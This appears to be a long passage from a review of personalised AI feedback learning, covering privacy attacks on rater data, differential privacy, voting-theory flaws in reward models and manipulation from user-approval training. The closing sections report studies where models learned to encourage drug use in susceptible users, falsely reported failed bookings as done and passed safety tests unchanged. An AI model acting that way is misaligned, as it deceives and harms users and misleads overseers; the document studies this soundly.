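Rater labels carry the same risk because they link one person's choices even without a name. In the interface study, two designers judging the same pair chose the same screen 62.4% of the time. If a pool as large as Netflix's had judged the same pairs and agreed at that rate, an attacker who knew 28 of a person's choices would expect fewer than one other person to match all of them by chance.

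Outsiders are less likely to know which screens someone preferred than which films they liked. In chatbot data, the text is the greater danger. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a prompt from a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease. A colleague might recognise this person from that one message, and could then use a rater label to find everything else the person had asked and chosen.

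An attacker can sometimes learn about people in the pool without seeing any records. In *You Might Also Like* (2011), Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues studied the lists of related items that shops and other websites publish. Suppose an attacker knows ten obscure books that someone owns. If another book rises in the lists for several of those ten at the same time, that person has probably just added it to their collection.

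On LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books, this method produced 58 guesses per user at 50% accuracy, or six at 90%. On Hunch, a recommendation site that published how answers to its questions varied together, it recovered a third of the test users' secret answers without error. It found much less in a larger simulation with the Netflix data, inferring 4.5% of active users' transactions at 90% accuracy. The attack works best on people with unusual tastes, who are also the people a population average serves worst.

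Calandrino and colleagues describe a second attack, in which the attacker creates a fake user that matches what they know about the target. A recommender that looks for similar users then suggests the target's other items to the fake user. The interface system, which describes a new user as a mixture of earlier ones, could leak in a similar way. If a fake user gave the answers Ana would give, the system could put most of the weight on Ana, and its predictions would then follow her other choices.

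### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change what an algorithm releases. The algorithm has to include some randomness, usually added noise. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here δ is a small allowance for failure, often 1 in 100,000 or less. Leaving δ aside, ε caps what an observer can learn from the output. An observer who starts out 50% sure of how a person answered a question can become at most 62% sure if ε is 0.5, 73% if it is 1, 95% if it is 3 and 99.97% if it is 8. The cap holds whatever else the observer knows, so public film ratings would not weaken it.

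How well differential privacy protects a person depends on what counts as a record. If each comparison is a record, the guarantee weakens with every comparison a person contributes. Fifty comparisons protected at ε = 1 each give that person an overall ε of 50, which offers practically no protection. User-level privacy instead treats everything a person contributed as a single record.

The simplest way to protect a choice is randomised response, which reports the true choice with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite otherwise. At ε = 1, it reports the truth 73% of the time. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* why this fails at user level. If a total ε of 3 is split across one user's 50 choices, each choice gets 0.06, and the system reports the truth 51.5% of the time. A developer would need roughly 1,100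 times as many comparisons to make up for the noise.

### A shared model learned privately

In 2021, Jain, Rush and colleagues, in *Differentially Private Model Personalization*, applied user-level privacy to a model much like the reward-feature model. All users share a table of numbers, U, that condenses d input features, x, into k shared ones. Each user also has k weights, v:

prediction = (Uᵀx) · v

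Training alternates between two steps. First, each user fits their weights, v, to their own examples using the current U. Then a server uses people's data and weights to improve U, adds enough noise to satisfy differential privacy, and publishes the result. Each round draws on a different group of people. At the end, every user fits their final weights using the published U. Those weights reveal something about the user's data, but only that user sees them.

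The guarantee covers what the server publishes but not what it receives. For simplicity, Jain and colleagues describe the server as a single trusted computer, but they expect real systems to use cryptography or noisy aggregation so that no one party has to see everyone's data.

Privacy greatly increases the number of users the method needs. Ignoring constant factors, learning U takes about dk users without privacy and k^2.5 · d^1.5 / ε with it. With 50 input features, two shared ones and ε = 1, that is 100 users without privacy and 2,000 with it. With 1,024 input features and 32 shared ones, values used in the reward-feature experiments, the numbers are about 33,000 and 190 million. Those experiments succeeded with 60 raters, who each made thousands of choices, so the formulas are a poor guide to exact numbers, but they show how steeply the number of users needed can rise with the size of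 the model.

*Private Model Personalization Revisited* (2025) gives a more encouraging error bound, whose privacy term is proportional to k/(nε), where n is the number of users, and does not grow with d.

In Jain and colleagues' method, privacy adds an error proportional to 1/(ε²n²), where n is the number of users, so doubling the number of users cuts this error to a quarter. The noise added for privacy doesn't directly increase the separate error from fitting a user's own weights.

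Jain and colleagues simulated 50,000 users with ten examples each, 50 input features and two shared ones. Ten examples are too few to fit 50 weights but enough to fit two. At an ε of about 5, the error was close to that of the same method without privacy. With the noise they report, a standard formula implies that an observer choosing between two possibilities for one person's data would be right at most 63% of the time. In the worst case, which is rare, an ε of 5 lets an observer go from 50% to 99.3% sure.

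In Jain and colleagues' simulation, a single private model for everyone did badly at every level of privacy. They drew the users' weights at random from a bell curve. If the curve was centred on zero, as is usual, the users' preferences cancelled out on average, so a single model was bound to do badly. Among real people, however, the population average has supplied most of the improvement.

### Losses measured in language models

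*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) protects a person's choice between two answers but not the text of the comparison. The method multiplies each comparison's penalty in DPO by a random factor that averages 1. This hides individual choices, and the errors it adds tend to cancel across a large batch. Preliminary training normally copies only the preferred answers, but here it treats both answers equally, so it reveals nothing about the choice.

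Cho and Sun protect the prompt, both answers and the choice between them. They leave the language model unchanged and privately train only a final layer that scores answers. They can then use the scores to select from the original model's answers without further loss of privacy.

Both studies used a public dataset of choices between chatbot answers, collected by Anthropic. The table shows the percentage of choices that the trained models ranked correctly.

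| Study and model | Protected | ε | Private | Not private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, Llama 3.2 | One choice | 1 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| Jiang and colleagues, Llama 3.2 | One choice | 0.5 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen 2.5, standard method | One choice and its text | 16 | 55 | 64 |
| Cho and Sun, Gemma | One choice and its text | 1 | 59.4 | not reported |

Across three models, protecting one choice at ε = 1 lowered scores by 1.2 to 2.7 points. Personalisation raised scores by only 0.7 to 1.4 points on PRISM, so even this limited protection could erase that gain. The smallest losses are close to the variation of about one point between repeated runs.

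The standard method adds noise to every parameter's update. Even at ε = 16, it lost almost two-thirds of the improvement over guessing, and training took six times as long. Cho and Sun avoided much of this noise by training few parameters. Their accuracy barely changed between ε = 0.5 (58.9%) and ε = 2 (59.7%), which suggests that the small final layer limited accuracy more than the noise did.

None of these methods protects everything a person contributed. Zhang and colleagues try to, although they too treat the text as public. Their method averages the training signal from all of one user's comparisons, discards users whose averages are far from the others, and adds noise to what remains. They tested it on choices between summaries, with 1,800 users and 50 comparisons each. At ε = 8, a two-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the same model without preference training in 63% of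 comparisons. At the stricter setting of ε = 3, it won only 39%, so private training had made the summaries worse.

Discarding outliers reduces the noise, but it could also remove the people personalisation is meant to help. In each batch, the method keeps a user only if their average is close to those of at least half the other users, so a minority with consistent but different tastes could have almost no influence on the model.

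### Keeping the comparisons on the device

Federated learning leaves each person's data on their own device. A server sends out a model, each device trains it on local data and returns the changes, and the server averages them. According to *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), existing methods for learning preferences this way produce one model for everybody or, at best, one for each group of similar users.

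One solution is to share only part of the model. In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) average the main model across devices but give each user a small adapter that never leaves the device. They describe the method's accuracy for individual users as competitive with ordinary federated training, so the benefit so far seems to be keeping the personal part private rather than improving predictions.

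In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) infer 32 numbers that describe each user's preferences. They split Anthropic's data among simulated users, giving half of them only choices about helpfulness and the other half only choices about harmlessness. With 100 users, their model's answers won 60% of comparisons with a fixed baseline on helpfulness and 92% on harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4o. A federated method with one shared reward model won 43% and 76% against the same baseline.

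With ten users instead of 100, the helpfulness figure was 73%. Koo and colleagues attribute such losses to each device having less data. They compared theirs only with other federated methods, so the results don't show how much accuracy a developer would gain by collecting the data in one place.

The comparisons stay on the device, but in each round participating devices send the server a summary of the user's preferences, consisting of the user's 32 numbers and their variances, 256 bytes in all. The server sorts users into types and passes the individual summaries on to the devices in the next round, without adding noise. The method works because these summaries clearly separate people who value helpfulness from people who value harmlessness. With real users, the same numbers might separate people by politics or religion. To hide preferences as well as the original text, federated learning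 therefore also needs differential privacy or encryption.

### Traits a new user never disclosed

All these protections are for people whose data is in the pool. A new user faces a different risk, because the system can use correlations learned from other people to infer something the user chose not to say.

Suppose 10% of people have some medical condition, and 60% of them prefer a certain style of answer, compared with 20% of everyone else. When a new user shows this preference, the probability that they have the condition rises from 10% to 25%. If the user shows two more preferences that are equally informative, and the three are related only through the condition, the probability rises to 50% and then 75%. A system could therefore infer a medical condition from three style preferences, even if the user never mentioned their health. The inference would be wrong for one in four such users,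 who may never find out that the system made it.

Differential privacy does not prevent this. It makes the published model almost the same whether or not any one person was in the pool, but the correlation doesn't depend on any one person. If the pool has 1,000 people with the condition, adding or removing one changes the 60% figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. At ε = 1, a standard method would add noise of about the same size, so the new user's 75% would hardly change.

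Reducing the inference would also reduce the benefit of pooling. *Privacy in Metalearning and Multitask Learning* (2024) proves that features learned privately from one group also work for people outside it, because the algorithm would have produced nearly the same features if a new person's data had been included. Developers want features that carry over to new users, but correlations with health or religion can carry over too.

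Choosing questions by information gain may add to the risk. The medical chatbot in the example asked about reassurance because the answer would best separate worried patients from students. The most useful question for personalisation can therefore also be the most revealing. Users can't protect themselves by keeping their data out of the pool, but a developer can reduce the risk by not predicting sensitive traits, limiting which preferences affect which predictions, or making the inferences on the user's own device.

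### What a stored history contains

To keep adapting to someone, a system has to store information about them. The forms this information can take differ in how much they reveal and how completely a user can delete them.

| What the system keeps | What it reveals to someone who obtains it | What has to go when the user deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| User weights (32 numbers, or 128 bytes) | Which answers the user would prefer, if the person also has the shared features | The weights |
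| A personal network or adapter (a million numbers or more) | The same, and possibly details of individual choices | The network or adapter |
| A text profile | Stated and inferred traits, in plain language | The profile and the chats behind it |
| Full chats | Everything the user typed, including about other people | The chats and anything derived from them |

User weights look anonymous but can reveal a person's views. Anyone who has them and the shared features could score two answers about abortion and predict which one the user would prefer. A text profile has the advantage that users can read and correct it. But if a user deletes a line and the system keeps the chats it came from, the system can write the line again.

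Where the data can be kept depends on how the system uses it. A phone could fit and store the weights of a reward-feature model. The server would then send 16 candidate answers with their feature scores, and the phone could choose one without sending the weights back. But if the conversation continues, the next request normally includes the chosen answer, which shows that the phone ranked it above the other 15. The server could gradually work out the weights from these choices.

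A text profile or history placed before the request has to go to the computer that runs the language model. That could be the user's own machine for a small open model like those in the T-POP experiments, but for the largest models it is the provider's server, which receives the user's requests anyway. Keeping all this data on the user's machine therefore usually means using a weaker model, and in the earlier experiments a better general model improved predictions more than personalisation did.

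Deletion is simplest when the system recalculates everything from the stored choices, as test-time training does. A deleted choice then no longer affects the next calculation. With P-DPO, the method behind the personal model in PRISM-X, deleting a user's weights does not undo the changes their ratings made to the shared model. Removing those changes exactly would mean retraining the shared model. If the developer had trained it with user-level differential privacy, it would be nearly the same without that user's ratings.

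### Is learning offline more private?

A new user can benefit from the population's average preferences without disclosing anything, which makes offline learning seem more private. But other people, such as the interface designers and PRISM's participants, had to disclose their preferences first.

These people were paid volunteers, but they can't take back published data. Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that once someone links a Netflix record to a name, the subscriber can't safely discuss the same films under a new pseudonym. T-POP requires more effort from its user, but it needs no other users' comparisons, and the user could keep all of their own comparisons on their own device.

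How much privacy protection reduces the usefulness of pooled data also depends on what the developer wants to learn. Estimating a population average takes only one comparison from each person, so protecting that comparison protects everything the person contributed. In this setting, Jiang and colleagues lost only one to three points at ε = 1. Learning correlations requires linked answers from the same person, which are harder to protect. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of comparisons per user from 5 to 50 while keeping the total fixed, the noise needed at ε = 3 more than tripled.

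Correlations also expose new users to unwanted inferences. In the CAPE experiment, the correlations and the five questions added little to the population average. A developer could therefore learn the average from one answer per person and fit everything else on the user's device. But user weights depend on shared features, which developers learn from several choices linked to the same person. Some people would still have to provide those linked choices, and they would need the strongest protection.

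## What pooled comparisons say about values

Collecting one anonymous choice from each person protects privacy well but leaves no record of who made which choice or how much it mattered to them. A reward model fitted to such data can rank one answer first even though another would benefit people more on average.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, the day of the week, a passing mood, and the instructions the rater was following. Labelling each choice with the rater's identity therefore captures only part of the hidden context.

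In one hypothetical example, a chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most students find this slightly more convenient, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

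### The Borda count theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an ordinary reward model handles hidden context by applying a voting rule, the Borda count, which the Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. An option's Borda count is its average chance of beating another option:

BC(a) = the average, over all options b, of P(a over b)

The fitted model scores a above b exactly when BC(a) is greater than BC(b). The theorem assumes a finite set of options, unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any score. Real reward models have limited data and must score answers that nobody has compared, so the theorem describes the ranking they tend towards.

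The proof uses a condition that must hold when training finishes. At that point, no small change to any score can lower the penalty, which requires, for every option a,

the sum, over the other options c, of sigmoid(r(a) − r(c)) = the sum, over the other options c, of P(a over c)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number a actually gets. If a won more often than b but its score were no higher, the model would predict no more wins for a than for b, so the equation couldn't hold for both. Option a must therefore have the higher score, whatever the reasons for people's choices.

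With three or more options, the result can be surprising. The table shows an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues in which each option benefits three groups differently.

| Option | Benefit to 60% of people | Benefit to 30% | Benefit to 10% | Average benefit | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

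A has the highest average benefit and beats both B and C by 60% to 40%. The reward model still ranks B first because B beats C by such a large margin. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can fail to rank first an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

The winner also depends on how often developers show each option. B comes first when all three options appear equally often. If A and B appeared equally often and C made up less than a quarter of the options shown, A would come first, even though nobody had changed their mind. People can also gain by lying. If a little over 10% of people, all of them supporters of A, claimed to prefer C to B, A would win.

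Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, checked how often the choice of options matters in practice. They estimated how much different groups liked each answer to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, then varied how often each answer would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking changed for 306 questions (20%), and the top answer changed for 136. On a question about buying an electric vehicle, when all the answers appeared equally often, the top-ranked answer was only the second or third preference of each political group.

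In other cases the Borda count works well. If everyone prefers one option to another, the pooled model ranks that option higher. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses this property to learn safety from a crowd with different goals. The model also ranks options by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option's value, as it might if people were just inconsistent. Its ranking can be wrong when an option is much better or worse for some people than for others.

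### Where the strength of preference disappears

Suppose 90% of people slightly prefer answer A to answer B, and A harms the other 10%. The table shows two versions of the example, which differ only in how serious the harm is.

| Harm from A | Value of A over B for 90% | Value of A over B for 10% | Average value of A over B | People who choose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | +1 | −5 | +0.4 | 90% |
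| Severe | +1 | −20 | −1.1 | 90% |

Both cases produce the same comparisons, even though A is better on average in the first and B is better in the second. A reward model would score A about 2.2 points above B in both. No algorithm can tell from these comparisons alone which option is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result with a similar pair of examples.

A comparison records which option a person prefers but not how strongly, so that information is lost before anyone pools the data. A person who gains 1 and a person who loses 20 each count as one vote. A larger sample would measure the 90% figure more precisely, but it would not recover the strength of people's preferences.

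If people are inconsistent, their choices reveal a little about how much they care, because people waver less when they care more. If everyone chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the values in the table as differences in score, the share choosing A would be 65.86% with moderate harm and 65.80% with severe harm. Detecting this difference would take millions of choices, and a tiny change in the majority's preference could produce the same effect.

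Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average value can be lost by learning from pooled comparisons. They assume that each person gives each answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by a Bradley-Terry formula that multiplies the difference in value by β. With β at 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Even at this β and with unlimited data, if each person makes only one comparison, every learning method has some population for which it achieves at most about 39% of the best possible average value. For large β, the worst case for an ordinary reward model is at least about twice as bad as for the best method. These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller.

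A higher average isn't always a better outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A few people enraged by any mention of another religion could outweigh a large majority who mildly welcome it.

### A spread of scores in place of one

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the model estimates a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, for each answer, and predicts

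P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 1, the prediction is 76%. If both are 3, it falls to 59%. The spread is meant to represent disagreement between contexts, so it doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulate.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's chatbot comparisons, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The type of request usually revealed which instruction the rater had followed, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite instruction. The relabelling made the hidden context stronger than in the original data.

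They then gave the reward models 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into producing something harmful. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. The distributional model in the table gives each answer a probability for each of ten possible scores. The cautious rule ranks answers by the 1% point of that distribution, a score near the bottom of the range, so it penalises answers that do badly in some contexts.

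| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious rule | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious rule cut the number of harmful answers preferred from 47 with the standard model to 25, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. Ranking by the mean was worse than using the standard model, so the benefit came from using the spread. The researchers scored existing answers and didn't train a chatbot. Their reward models were built on Llama 2, so these results don't show how easily anyone could jailbreak a late-2026 model.

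Shirali and colleagues later proved a more basic limit. The usual kinds of estimator can't reliably use anonymous comparisons to recover how much people differ in the strength of their preferences. The estimated spread therefore depends partly on the distribution shape the method assumes. In the 90/10 example, the model would estimate the same spread whether the harm was moderate or severe. A developer could take the estimate as a reason to look more closely at answer A, but couldn't learn from it how much A hurts anyone.

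Other methods model groups instead of a spread of preferences. *MiCRo* (2025) fits a mixture of Bradley-Terry models whose proportions depend on the request. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate objective and looks for policies where no group could gain without another losing. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) that developers who can't see how raters differ need preferences among three answers, not just two.

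### What rater labels restore

Asking each person to choose twice can help show whether people have different fixed tastes or waver between answers. In the earlier example, 70% of choices favoured the short answer, either because 70% of people always picked it or because each person picked it 70% of the time. If developers ask everyone twice, about 70% of people will pick the short answer both times in the first case, but only about 49% in the second. Shirali and colleagues use linked pairs of choices in this way to estimate how much preferences vary, then add a correction to DPO that brings the result closer to the average reward.

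A developer with enough data can learn the average reward exactly if every type of user labels every pair. Suppose there are three equally common types of user. For two of them, A is worth 1 more than B, and for the third it is worth 3 less. B is better on average, but A wins 50.3% of the individual votes. If one user of each type votes, all three choose A 2.5% of the time and B 6.9% of the time, so B wins 73% of the unanimous votes. Keeping only the unanimous votes works because the odds of a unanimous vote for A rather than B are e raised to the sum of the three differences, here e^(−1).

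The method discards 91% of the data in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the generator directly on such votes must discard every disagreement to find the right answer. A developer can avoid discarding data by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but this takes more computation and storage.

The researchers tested the unanimous-vote method on three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for generators. But the method used many more votes than the ordinary one, because the researchers kept drawing new votes on each pair until all three types agreed, which would require real people to answer the same question repeatedly.

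*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average preference without rater labels by recording how long each choice takes. In the paper's model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option by a fixed amount. The evidence reaches that amount sooner when the preference is strong, so a quick vote for one option counts for more than a slow vote for the other.

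The test used 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The aim was to estimate the direction of the average person's preferences, meaning the relative weight on money and delay. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimate was about 3.6 degrees off when it included response times and about 6.5 degrees off when it used choices alone, and both errors are small. Chatbot answers take time to read, so a slow choice between them could mean a long answer instead of a weak preference.

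### Comparing strength of feeling between people

Gölz and colleagues point out that a developer could recover one person's scores, apart from an arbitrary constant, from many repeated choices. But the scale of those scores depends on how consistently the person chooses. If Ana picks A over B 73% of the time, her scores differ by 1. If Ben picks B 95% of the time, his differ by about 3 in the other direction. Ben may care three times as much as Ana, or he may pay more attention. More labelled choices can't settle this, because both explanations predict the same choices.

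Pooled comparisons record which answer people prefer, but not how strongly. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, note that nearly everyone would choose an answer without a spelling mistake over one with it, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice. The win rates are almost the same, although the second choice matters far more. They asked raters how much they would pay for the better answer, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. This took only 6% to 10% longer than ordinary comparisons. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone.

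Rich people can pay more for the same benefit, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's payments by that rater's standard deviation. This gives everyone's payments the same spread, but it also removes any real difference in how strongly people feel overall. Each method here has to treat something as equal across people.

| Source | Data | What it treats as equal |
|---|---|---|
| Gölz and colleagues | Choices | The limits of possible value and the randomness of choices |
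| Shirali and colleagues | Choices with information about the rater | The randomness of choices |
| Echenique and colleagues | Choices and response times | The evidence people need before choosing |
| Whitfill and Slocum | Stated payments | The variation in each person's payments |

These assumptions may be reasonable, but the data can't confirm them. A careful person who always takes a long time would appear indifferent under the response-time method.

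Personalisation avoids much of this problem. In the 90/10 example, a system that knows which answer each user prefers can give A to the 90% and B to the 10%. The problem returns when the system doesn't yet know a user's preference. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices favours A regardless of the harm, but B is the better default if the harm is severe. Strength of feeling can also matter for a single user when training changes answers to many requests at once. In a DPO run by Whitfill and Slocum, the penalty fell overall but rose for 27% of prompts, and the data did not show whether those prompts were the important ones.

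### Whether choices are evidence of values

Even a perfect prediction of what someone will choose might not show what that person values. There is still a serious case for learning values from comparisons, because choices show what people do when two good things conflict, which a list of stated values doesn't. Choices also reflect preferences that people can't explain.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject this approach as a general account of values, but acknowledge that economics has had great success treating people as acting on their preferences. Theorems also show that a single score can represent someone's preferences if those preferences are consistent in certain ways. A reward model can include features such as honesty and kindness, and a user's weights then describe how that person trades one off against the other. If the weights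 predict choices on new subjects, they have probably captured something stable. When people choose badly because they lack information, a system could aim for what they would choose if they knew more.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a preference only ranks two options and leaves out the reasons. Suppose two people choose a short answer about a diagnosis, one because she is busy and the other because the details frighten him. On a free afternoon she might want the long version, while he still wouldn't. A system that learned only from their identical past choices would treat them alike. On this view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values in each situation, so a system that learns only the preferences may generalise in ways they would reject.

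Some values may also have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to rank the options, yet not consider them equal. If they were equal, adding $100 to one option should settle the choice, but it probably wouldn't. A forced comparison records a choice anyway, and a single score can represent the hesitation only as a near-tie. Distributional preference learning has the same problem, because each of its possible scores still puts everything on one scale.

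Preferences also depend on circumstances and on other people. Someone with few opportunities may learn to want little, and a parent's preferences include the child's welfare. A system that aims for informed preferences can correct a factual mistake, but doing so doesn't settle whether it should serve a person's present values or the different ones they may hold in ten years. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have the people affected negotiate standards for an AI system's role, such as the standards of a good assistant. This avoids adding up how strongly people feel, but it requires them to agree, and someone has to decide what happens when they don't.

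Agreement may be easier to reach than comparisons suggest. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 107 prompts, each with ratings from three people. It counted an answer as having majority support if at least two of the three found it acceptable, and 79.4% of prompts had more than one such answer. Forcing people to pick a single best answer can therefore make a difference in taste look like a conflict of values.

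The two sides are closer on narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for decisions such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost. Choosing a screen layout or reply length is similar, so their objections do little to weaken the prediction results for those tasks. The objections are much stronger against treating the same weights as a description of what a person cares about. Shirali and colleagues, who favour learning an average reward, also warn against using a trained model to represent what a population values. This distinction between preferences and values is easy to miss in the field. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most didn't define values and used preferences as a stand-in.

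Developers could test whether a system has learned someone's reasons as well as their choices. For example, one reader might choose a short answer because they are busy, and another because they are frightened. Developers could ask each reader why they chose it, then offer each a long but reassuring explanation when neither is in a hurry. A system that had learned only a preference for short answers would predict the same choice for both.

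## When feedback comes from the users a system influences

Asking users for their reasons is less informative if the system has helped shape them. Earlier sections treated changing tastes as something a system has to keep up with, but a system that learns from a user's approval can also change those tastes. It can win approval by writing better answers, by flattering the user, or by making the user want what it already offers.

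### When today's output changes tomorrow's preference

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with a small example. Each day, a system either shows Bob conspiracy theories or leaves him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and scores the first batch at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every later batch at +100. If the system then leaves him alone, he goes back to disliking them. Suppose the original Bob scores a day without conspiracy theories at 0.

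The total over T days is

r(a₁, θ₁) + r(a₂, θ₂) + … + r(a_T, θ_T)

Here, a is the system's action on a given day and θ is Bob's preferences that day. An ordinary reward model keeps θ fixed. In this one, each day's action also determines the next day's θ, so the system can raise its total reward by changing the person who scores it. The conspiracy theories total 0 over two days and come out ahead from the third day. After ten days, the result depends on whose preferences count.

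| Preferences used to score all ten days | Conspiracy theories every day | None |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's on each day | +800 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | +1,000 | 0 |

Recommenders that maximise clicks roughly follow the preferences a user has at the time of each click. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard chatbot training is closer to following the preferences a user has at the end of an interaction, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

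Most people would side with the original Bob. But the same scores could also describe a man who hates exercise until a fitness app gets him into the habit, and many people would side with his later self.

Always using the original preferences causes other problems. In another of the paper's examples, developers fit a personal reward model to Charlie, a therapy chatbot user, while he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot then keeps encouraging this thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question it. User weights that a developer fits once and freezes can therefore hold someone to an old preference, while continual adaptation gives the system an incentive to change what that person prefers.

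A system that plans less far ahead still has an incentive to influence users. If it looks only one day ahead, it won't convert Bob, but it may serve clickbait, which gets clicks today and loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule, under which the system may act only in ways that every version of the user would find at least as good as having no system. Under this rule, the system would leave Bob alone. Each of the eight objectives they compare either allows influence that people might object to or risks being too cautious to be useful.

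### An experiment with susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would lead a model to act on such incentives. They started with a version of Llama 3 that Meta had trained to be safe, and had other language models play its users. The users gave each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, training made the approved replies more likely, and the cycle repeated. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. In another, they asked the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed without their being able to see it.

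When every user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and said that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers had instructed the therapy users to approve of encouragement, so the model's encouragement of drug use isn't very surprising.

In a second, more informative test, only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, with backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the others appropriate advice.

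A system can gain approval by treating even 2% of users differently. Suppose these users are susceptible and approve only of encouragement, while everyone else approves only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice wins 98% approval, but telling the groups apart and giving each the replies it approves of wins 100%. The majority never sees the harmful replies, so it can't object to them. Personalisation is also meant to cater to minorities, and thumbs-up ratings don't show whether a minority has unusual tastes or is easy to exploit.

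The model learned from all the users' ratings together which cues marked a susceptible person, then recognised those cues in new conversations. It could therefore flatter a susceptible person in its first reply. Learning from one person's ratings alone would take longer. If someone approves of 80% of flattering answers and 60% of plain ones, a system needs about 40 ratings of each kind to distinguish the difference from chance.

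Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having GPT-4o-mini discard harmful conversations before training often helped more. For example, it stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

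Dong and colleagues could detect the loss of safety from fine-tuning in benchmark scores. In this study, however, a model trained with 2% of users susceptible scored the same on tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Adding safety examples improved models' scores on such tests without fixing their behaviour, which could falsely reassure a developer.

Because the researchers decided how the susceptible users would respond, the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such replies. They saw similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but didn't test any as capable as the leading models of late 2026. They expect giving each user a separate adapter would make the problem worse, but didn't test this.

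### What real users approve of

Later evidence from real users is consistent with this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated, looking for those that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by confirming a persecution fantasy or scripting messages to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

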